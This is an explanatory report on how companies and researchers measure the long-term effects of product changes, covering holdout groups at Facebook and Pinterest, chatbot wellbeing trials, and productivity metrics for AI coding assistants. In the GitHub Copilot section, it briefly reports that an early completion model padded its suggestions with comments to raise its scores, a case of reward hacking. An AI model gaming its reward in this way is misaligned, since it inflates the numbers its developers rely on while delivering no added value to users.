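A company that wanted a surrogate for benefit would first have to measure benefit directly in at least some users, for instance by asking them three months later how a decision turned out. It could then look for early signals that predicted the answers, and run long experiments to check that changes which improved the signals also improved the outcome.

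## What do long-running holdout groups and trials show?

The most reliable way to learn a change's long-term effect is to withhold it from some users and wait. Large online platforms do this with holdout groups, which are random samples of users who don't get one or more changes for months or years. Results from a few of these groups are public, and they include effects that a two-week test would have missed or mismeasured. No AI company seems to have published anything similar for its assistant, so the evidence on chatbots comes mostly from research trials lasting two to four weeks.

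### How a holdout works

The simplest holdout withholds one feature. Suppose a company adds memory to its assistant but leaves a random 1% of users without it for a year, while giving them every other update. If the two groups' behavior at the end of the year differs by more than chance would explain, memory caused the difference.

A company can also withhold everything it launches in a period from a small group of users. According to Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, most product teams on Facebook's main app set aside 1% to 5% of users at the start of each half-year. At the end of the half-year, they compare these users with people who received the new features, then end the holdout and start another. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms use such comparisons as team goals, typically over six to twelve months.

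Adding up the results of separate tests wouldn't give the same answer as a holdout, because of the winner's curse. Datadog, which sells testing software, points out that the sum includes the inflated gains of individual winners, whereas a holdout measures all the launches together. If ten launches each showed a 1% gain, a team might claim about 10% while the holdout showed 4%. Features can also interfere with each other. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which changes that did well individually had a negative combined effect over several months. That could happen if several teams each added a useful notification and users responded by turning notifications off.

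The result also depends on the comparison group. GrowthBook, another software vendor, describes comparing a 5% holdout with a small random sample of ordinary users, who were exposed to failed tests as well as launched features. This measures the combined effect of the quarter's tests and launches. The company can also set aside another 5% of users who receive only the launched features. Comparing them with the holdout measures the value of the launched features alone.

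### What a holdout costs

During a holdout, engineers have to keep the old version working alongside each new feature instead of deleting it. If the changes are good, the held-out users also get a worse product. On a service with 500 million users, a 1% holdout affects 5 million people.

Some of those people may leave, which can distort the comparison. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people. After a year, 800 of those with the new version remain and visit 10 times a month, while 700 of the held-out users, who have the old version, remain and visit 11 times because the least keen have gone. The old version looks better among the people who stayed. Counting everyone who left as zero visits gives 8.0 monthly visits per original member with the new version and 7.7 with the old one, so the new version led to more visits overall. A survey on loneliness can't be corrected this way, because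 people who have left may still be lonely and their scores can't be assumed to be zero.

The new version may also change during the experiment. Suppose a company launches a feature in January that raises a metric by 1%, one in April that lowers it by 0.5% and one in September that raises it by 2%. If the effects add up, the December comparison shows a gain of 2.5% but doesn't show that the April feature did harm. Sigerson and colleagues add that some algorithms change even without active development, because they learn from new data. A long holdout therefore often measures the combined effect of successive versions, and the company needs separate tests to find out which of them helped.

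### Facebook's integrity holdout

Facebook's ranking formula rewards predicted engagement but also includes quality terms that push low-quality posts down. Facebook removed some of these terms for a random group of users, which it called the minimal integrity holdout. The largest effects came from the terms aimed at clickbait and at ad farms, sites that exist mainly to show advertising.

After one month, the group was more active by most measures, with impressions (the number of times posts appeared on users' screens) up by about 0.4%. After two years, it was less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the early result from a 2019 internal Facebook document and the later one from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't say how much less active the group was after two years or give a margin of error for either result.

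A team that judged the quality terms after a month could have concluded that they were reducing activity on Facebook and removed them for everyone. The public accounts don't show when the gain from removing them became a loss, so even a six-month holdout might have been too short to reveal the mistake.

The obvious explanation for the later loss is that people gradually tired of the clickbait. Part of the loss may also come from changes to everyone else's ranking. Facebook presumably kept improving that ranking during those two years, and if it strengthened the quality terms that the held-out users didn't get, the difference between the two groups' rankings grew.

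Even with a long experiment, researchers still have to choose which metric to use. Twitter began keeping some users on a mostly chronological feed in 2016. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, while the share of posts that were "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher. Together, these figures imply they saw about a third fewer such posts in total, so the chronological feed was better when measured by the total, even though it was worse when measured by the share.

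### Pinterest's badges and Facebook's ad-free users

Pinterest tested badges for more than a year, and the gain in daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. The effect stayed positive, so Pinterest would have been right to keep badges on the early evidence if it cared only about daily use. But for every 100 million daily users, it would have expected 7 million more and got 2.5 million. An error that large could change the decision if badges also did some harm, such as annoying people, that didn't fade along with the gain.

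Facebook's ad-free holdout has run for much longer. Since launching its internal testing platform in 2013, the company has kept a random 0.5% of users free of ads without telling them. That is over 15 million of its more than 3 billion users. In 2022, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a team of academic economists and Meta staff, used this group to study whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*).

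The researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the ad-free group. They used choices with real money at stake to estimate how much people would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The estimate was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about $0.90 was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the effect of ads ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. However, people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook.

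Ads may have reduced value to the user by as much as they reduced time spent, even though the two results seem to disagree. A 9.4% loss of value would be about $3.00, which is just inside the interval. Even with more than 50,000 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10% or more.

There was also no clear sign that the harm builds up over the years. Among the third of users who had been on Facebook longest, those with ads valued it $1.64 more than those without, though the interval ran from −$4.04 to +$7.31. The survey would have missed anyone who disliked ads enough to leave, but the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time, which suggests that ads hadn't driven many more people away.

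An independent experiment found a similar effect on time spent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of ads raised time on the platform by 6%. By the same measure, Facebook's ad-free users spent about 10% more time than people with ads. The larger effect could come from longer exposure, the removal of the remaining ads or the different sample.

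### Why an AI assistant is harder to hold out

No AI company appears to have published results from a long-term holdout of its assistant's users, though some may keep one. OpenAI has the expertise, since it bought Statsig, whose blog recommends holdouts. The long single-feature tests that Sigerson and colleagues attribute to named companies covered search ads, notifications, badges and rental prices.

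AI companies replace their models quickly, which makes long holdouts harder to run. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI cut off most users' access to the old model, The Decoder reports. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option after protests, but scheduled its shutdown for 13 February 2026. A one-year holdout that began with GPT-5's launch would have required OpenAI to keep GPT-4o running for six months after that date.

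Keeping a holdout group on an older model can also deny those users a safer one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Holding back 0.5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have denied 4 million people that improvement. Many of them would also have noticed, unlike Facebook's ad-free users, who don't know that they are in an experiment. ChatGPT users protested when their model changed.

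Held-out users can also start using a rival product. YipitData, a market research firm, followed a panel of people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. About 6% were also paying for Claude. Six months later, 72.5% of these dual subscribers were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the others. The panel may miss some cancellations, and it excludes free users, who can try a rival at no cost.

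The comparison is weaker when held-out users switch to a rival product. Suppose a new model lowers the quality of users' decisions by 2 points, and a quarter of the held-out users move to a rival whose model does the same harm. The measured difference is then only 1.5 points. OpenAI can see that these people use ChatGPT less, but not what they do elsewhere.

A company could avoid some of these problems by holding out a trait instead of a model. It could give everyone each new model but instruct a small group's version not to offer unearned praise. This would resemble Facebook's integrity holdout, in which people kept receiving the current product with a few terms removed. The company would still have to check that the instruction had the same effect on each new model.

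### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers can run their own trials, but they have to find participants and keep them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 28 of 183 people dropped out within 21 days, and only 133 answered the follow-up survey four weeks later. But *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) tested AI exercise companions for six months, partly to let the novelty wear off, and followed people for three more months after the support ended.

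*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

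Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomize time spent.

The differences between the randomized groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people with the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower than text users on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The adjustment is a problem because the version people received affected how long they used it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. If extra use causes harm, adjusting for time leaves out part of the engaging voice's effect.

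Average loneliness and socializing both fell over the month. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot. The trial compared ways of using ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

The trial was also too small to study the people who may be most at risk. Its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of 981 users would include one or two of them.

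### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute compared versions of a Llama chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. A version that sought one more strongly might joke, express emotion or claim experiences of its own. The researchers varied this one trait with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding a positive multiple of the vector makes the model warmer, and adding a negative multiple makes it colder.

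Over four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of an AI chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose.

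A test on the first day would therefore have picked the same winner but overstated its advantage almost threefold. At the average rate of change, the gap would have closed after about 12 more sessions, but it is unknown whether it would have reversed or settled at a small advantage. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions throughout, so a company that asked about helpfulness would not have overstated the advantage in this way.

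Attachment, by contrast, was higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and users of these versions scored 6 points higher on average. The difference grew over the month. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. Among 1,506 other people who talked to the model only once, the relationship-seeking versions had no significant effect on that intention a month later.

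Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. But relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with an interval from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

If attachment brings people back, a longer launch test that counts return visits could favour the warm version even as users come to enjoy it less. The trial can't confirm this, because the researchers paid people to complete scheduled sessions and measured their intentions, not whether they would have returned by choice. They also didn't randomly assign people to the daily or the single-session study, so comparing those two studies directly gives weaker evidence than comparing the warm and cold versions.

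### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that the OpenAI–MIT trial lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, which made it harder to switch to another assistant, and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

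The table shows how the 14-day group's change from its starting point differed from the one-day group's. The follow-up row compares the groups two weeks after the experiment, adjusted for loneliness at the start.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness at follow-up | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
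| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Some people in the 14-day group wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from an AI, which could plausibly explain the fall in loneliness. The effect is small, though. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had gone without AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time. Emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

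The groups differed in other ways too. People who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day, and the money or a sense of achievement might have affected their answers. Of the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. This gap alone could explain the result only if the extra dropouts from the one-day group were about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after correcting for dropouts. But they had planned the sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect they found was much smaller, so it needs to be replicated.

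The follow-up is harder to interpret, partly because only 442 people took part. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the other group, but ChatGPT records shared by some participants showed no significant difference in use. The 14-day group's social habits may have changed for longer than their use of AI did, or the people who answered may not have been typical.

The experiment also doesn't show that people would be better off without AI. Everyone who took part had agreed to give it up for $40 a week, so the sample excludes those who value it most. Working time hardly changed, but the researchers didn't measure how much people got done or how well. Because the extension blocked every major assistant at once, a company can't use the results to determine which version of its own model would leave users less lonely.

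## Does accepting code suggestions mean developers get more done?

Productivity with AI is easier to measure in programming than in most other work, because developers leave dated records of what they wrote, deleted and released. One long-standing quick metric is the share of an assistant's suggestions that developers accept. That share is only weakly linked to how productive developers feel, and in one randomized trial, developers using AI felt faster but worked more slowly. Larger studies find that AI tools raise output, but they increase lines of code far more than finished software.

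### Acceptance rate and its variants

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, launched its assistant Copilot in 2022 as a form of autocomplete. Copilot predicts the code a developer will type next, and she can accept the suggestion or keep typing. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, a study by GitHub staff, put Copilot's rate at 27% and compared it with several related metrics:

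| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions ÷ displayed suggestions |
| Acceptances per opportunity | Accepted suggestions ÷ moments when the tool could have made one |
| Persistence rate | Share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30, 120, 300 or 600 seconds |
| Fuzzy persistence rate | The same, but allowing edits to up to about a third of the text |
| Contribution speed | Characters in accepted suggestions per hour of coding |

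A tool can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose a developer's day contains 1,000 moments when a suggestion would be possible. The tool shows 400 suggestions and she accepts 120, or 30%. Its engineers then hide the suggestions with the lowest confidence scores, so it shows 200 and she accepts 90. The acceptance rate has risen to 45%, but she gets 30 fewer useful suggestions, and acceptances per opportunity have fallen from 12% to 9%. She may still prefer the new version because she has only 110 unwanted suggestions to read and dismiss instead of 280, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether that is worth losing the 30 useful ones.

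Shorter suggestions can also raise the acceptance rate while saving less typing. If the tool offers complete lines of 60 characters and a developer accepts 30 out of 100, it saves her 1,800 characters of typing. If it offers only the next 10 characters, it makes fewer mistakes and she might accept 50 out of 100, but that saves her only 500 characters.

Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, an article from a Copilot competitor, argues that Copilot's acceptance rate looks good partly because Copilot attempts fewer suggestions. It recommends counting accepted characters per opportunity and claims that nobody can inflate this number much. That claim is too strong, since a tool could write ten lines where three would do. Checking whether accepted code persists after ten minutes can miss bugs that may take developers much longer to find, so an invoicing program that goes wrong at the end of the month still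 counts as a success.

### What GitHub's 2022 study found

Ziegler and colleagues emailed 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot, and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with 12 statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity.

Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance rate predicted this score better than any other metric they tried. However, the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in the score (0.24 squared). They concluded that it was suitable for coarse monitoring and that finer judgments needed other methods.

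The study did not measure how much work people finished. People who like Copilot may both accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly. Only about 12% of those invited sent a usable reply. The study also compared different developers with each other, so it can't show that an update that raises acceptance makes the same developer more productive. Ziegler and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 25 participants that found no significant correlation between task time and survey answers, though such a small experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

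Persistence correlated less well with perceived productivity than acceptance did. The researchers suggest that after a while a suggestion becomes part of the code, and later edits have little to do with Copilot. Developers may also judge a suggestion when they accept it, before they discover its faults. In that case, the weaker correlation would reflect a limit of the survey and wouldn't mean that persistence is a worse guide to useful work.

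### New targets at GitHub and Cursor

*The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company added other targets, including the number of characters that developers accept and keep. By GitHub's own figures, a new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version had learned to pad its suggestions with comments, a case of reward hacking, so GitHub began penalizing unnecessary comments.

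Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its completion model directly on whether users accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If she accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

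0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore gives the model a higher expected reward than making none only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length. The company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, users who previously rejected 70 suggestions would now reject about 49. Developers may well value that, but the figures don't show that they got more done.

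By March 2026, Cursor was also training Composer, its coding agent, a model that can edit several files and run programs to complete a task. In Cursor's A/B test, a new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints. These are again Cursor's own figures, and the company doesn't link kept edits or dissatisfied follow-ups to finished software.

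GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for one Copilot feature and tests them offline, through use by its own staff, and in online A/B experiments. Even a small bias in the metric could therefore add up quickly.

### Trials that timed the work

Early randomized trials found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote an HTTP server, a program that sends pages to web browsers, as quickly as they could with or without Copilot. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, GitHub's own researchers found that the 95 participants worked 55% faster with Copilot. The consulting firm McKinsey found similar time savings among more than forty of its own developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of 21% to 56% in controlled experiments on isolated tasks.

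These gains were mostly on tasks that researchers had set, such as writing a server from scratch. Code like that doesn't have to fit into years of existing code or satisfy a colleague who will maintain it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an AI evaluation organization, tested more realistic work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

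Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

This is strong evidence against using developers' impressions to validate a metric, the way GitHub's acceptance study did. The developers in this trial may have felt faster because AI made the work less tiring, which is a real benefit but doesn't save time. The slowdown is less certain, since the trial had only 16 developers and the confidence interval comes close to zero.

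The choice of tasks may also have biased the result. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he hadn't submitted some important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also thought a slowdown had become much harder to believe because models had improved so much since he took part.

### Why METR's follow-up was inconclusive

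METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI would cut that time by 45% on half of them and by 5% on the other half. Her average saving is 25%, but if she submits only the tasks where AI helps least, the trial measures 5%.

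Some developers also failed to complete tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they tended to abandon the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

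*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates the trial's overall speed-up at 6%, or 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers under deliberately generous assumptions. The author doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but the adjustment shows that selection could hide a substantial gain.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

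He and colleagues studied what happened after the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told developers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the project. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

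The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output to 1.46 times what it would have been. The gain was about 12% when developers started using AI and grew as they used it more.

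The company didn't randomize access, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Developers may have used AI more because they were getting more done. With other methods, estimates of the average gain after adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest, 14% and 18%, were not statistically significant. The setting was also unusually favourable because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools.

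Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet management's target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 and output rose when individuals started using AI, not when management announced it. Larger pull requests may still partly reflect wordier code, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show how much the added code accomplished.

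The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't measure slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The checks before a merge had also become weaker. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

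The cost of Claude Code, one of the company's tools, also rose about twelvefold per pull request between July 2025 and April 2026. Monthly spending on the tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7. The company's chosen metric included neither this cost nor the loss of human review.

### From lines of code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought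 it to 180%.

The effect was much smaller for output closer to a finished product. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks in human work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They model each stage as a combination of AI-assisted output from the stage before and human effort. In a simplified version with equal weights, where both inputs start at 1:

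output = (½ × code^ρ + ½ × human effort^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The researchers estimate this elasticity at 0.25, so ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code rises tenfold, output rises by only 26%, and adding more code would barely raise it further.

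The researchers estimated the elasticity from the same decline it is meant to explain, so it isn't independent proof of a bottleneck. Some of the decline may come from measuring output in lines of code. If AI writes three lines where a person would write one, the line count triples although the program does nothing more. A bottleneck and inflated line counts probably each explain part of the decline, and both make releases a better guide to finished work than lines of code.

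Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not. More apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which is what many developers work on.

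The study wasn't randomized, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers found no sign that adopters' output was already rising faster before adoption. As a check, they also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These checks make it less likely that timing explains the whole effect, but the estimated effect could still be somewhat too large.

### Why the studies disagree

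The results differ partly because people worked on different kinds of code. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not statistically significant. That fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects and the fast results on a server written from scratch. Someone who knows a large project well may take longer to explain a change to an AI and check the result than to write it herself. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

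Tools have also improved. The early trials tested autocomplete, whereas many developers now hand whole tasks to agents. Demirer et al. found larger effects with each generation, and METR's returning developers went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speed-up. But He et al. couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

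Findings conflict on whether experienced developers benefit more from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarizes a study of about 160,000 developers in which less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones gained from it. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports an overall rise in output of 3.6% in that study. Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers gained more, while He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Years in the profession, recent activity and familiarity with a project are different kinds of experience, and METR's developers stood out mainly for their familiarity with their projects.

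Studies can also disagree because some measure time per task and others measure total output. Suppose a developer takes an hour per task without AI. With agents, each task takes 80 minutes from start to finish, but she can run two at once, so she completes 1.5 tasks an hour. A trial that timed single tasks would show each one taking a third longer, while a count of pull requests would show a 50% gain.

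Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different productivity measures, though a typical study used only five. They conclude that coding assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### When agents write the whole change

When an agent writes an entire pull request, merging it resembles accepting a code suggestion. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, sampled 2,019 pull requests from developers who used Claude. The same person had opened and merged 95% of them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median time to merge was under half an hour. A merge therefore often reflects one person's quick approval, much as a thumbs-up does.

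Hua used an interruption in access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to test whether a better model helps developers. A US export-control directive cut off access from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had never used it, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

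The result doesn't show that the models were equally useful. In a separate analysis of model upgrades, developers were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests before they switched, so a better model could have raised the rate by at most 5.5 points. A better model might instead let people attempt harder work, which a merge rate wouldn't show. Hua also estimated that upgrades raised merged pull requests per week by 2.4%, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%. That comparison covered only the weeks before and after each switch, and at He and colleagues' company most of the gain took months to appear.

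*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories, mostly from AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

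By the end of 2026, the evidence suggests that developers do produce more software with AI, especially in newer projects. The increase in useful software is smaller and much less certain, and neither acceptance rates nor merges can measure it. Developers' own estimates can't resolve that uncertainty either, although METR still considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

METR is considering trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but the keenest AI users might refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. A company comparing two models could avoid the first problem, since nobody would have to work without AI. It could randomly assign teams to one model or the other for six months, then count the features that customers use and the faults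 they report. (Whether developers still understand their code is a separate outcome. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of people building websites, found that agents raised productivity but harmed understanding.)

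## Do people rate answers differently after time has passed?

A delayed rating is a rating that a user gives an answer after seeing its consequences. Someone who asks an assistant which used car to buy could rate the answer a month later, when she knows how the car runs. A persuasive but wrong answer would probably get a lower rating then than on the day she received it, so delayed ratings should favor answers that help over answers that only seem helpful. The few direct tests suggest that people change their ratings when they learn that an answer misled them. But the largest change comes from an experiment with imaginary purchases, and a study that asked people to rate their own chatbot conversations twice had only eight participants.

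### Impulse and second thoughts

People can also change their minds without learning anything new. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user of a social media feed as having two sets of preferences. Her impulsive side moves on to the next post whenever the current one hooks it. Her considered side decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to stay when the impulsive side isn't hooked. The model counts only the considered side's preferences as her real benefit. In its basic version:

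posts viewed per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the considered side still wants more after each post, and p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive side. The average value of a post she wants to see is v, and W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time. The first term in each formula covers the posts she wanted, and the second covers those she views after she stops wanting more.

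Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its posts harder and harder to leave:

| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

When p is above about 0.91, the drawbacks of a visit outweigh its benefits for her, so she stops coming. A company that tracked only the length of visits would see steady gains and then a sudden loss.

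Longer visits can also be a good sign. If p stayed at 0 and better posts raised q to about 0.89, she would again view about nine posts, but her benefit would be 18 instead of 6. The company can't distinguish these cases by visit length, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys. If satisfaction rises with visit length but falls for the longest visits, the content is probably valuable but too hard to leave. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay.

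This theory is about feeds and assumes that people's later judgments are the right ones. It fits companion apps that keep users talking when they try to say goodbye. It may also fit a user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that takes her side in a quarrel, then thinks less of it the next morning. A company could detect that change of mind within a day, but it would have to wait much longer for a user to learn how a decision turned out.

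### Before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of what happens when people learn the outcome. Its chatbot helps a customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. In ordinary training, an evaluator rates the chatbot right after the conversation. In the paper's method, a model first simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets her needs, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating. A large language model served as the evaluator during training.

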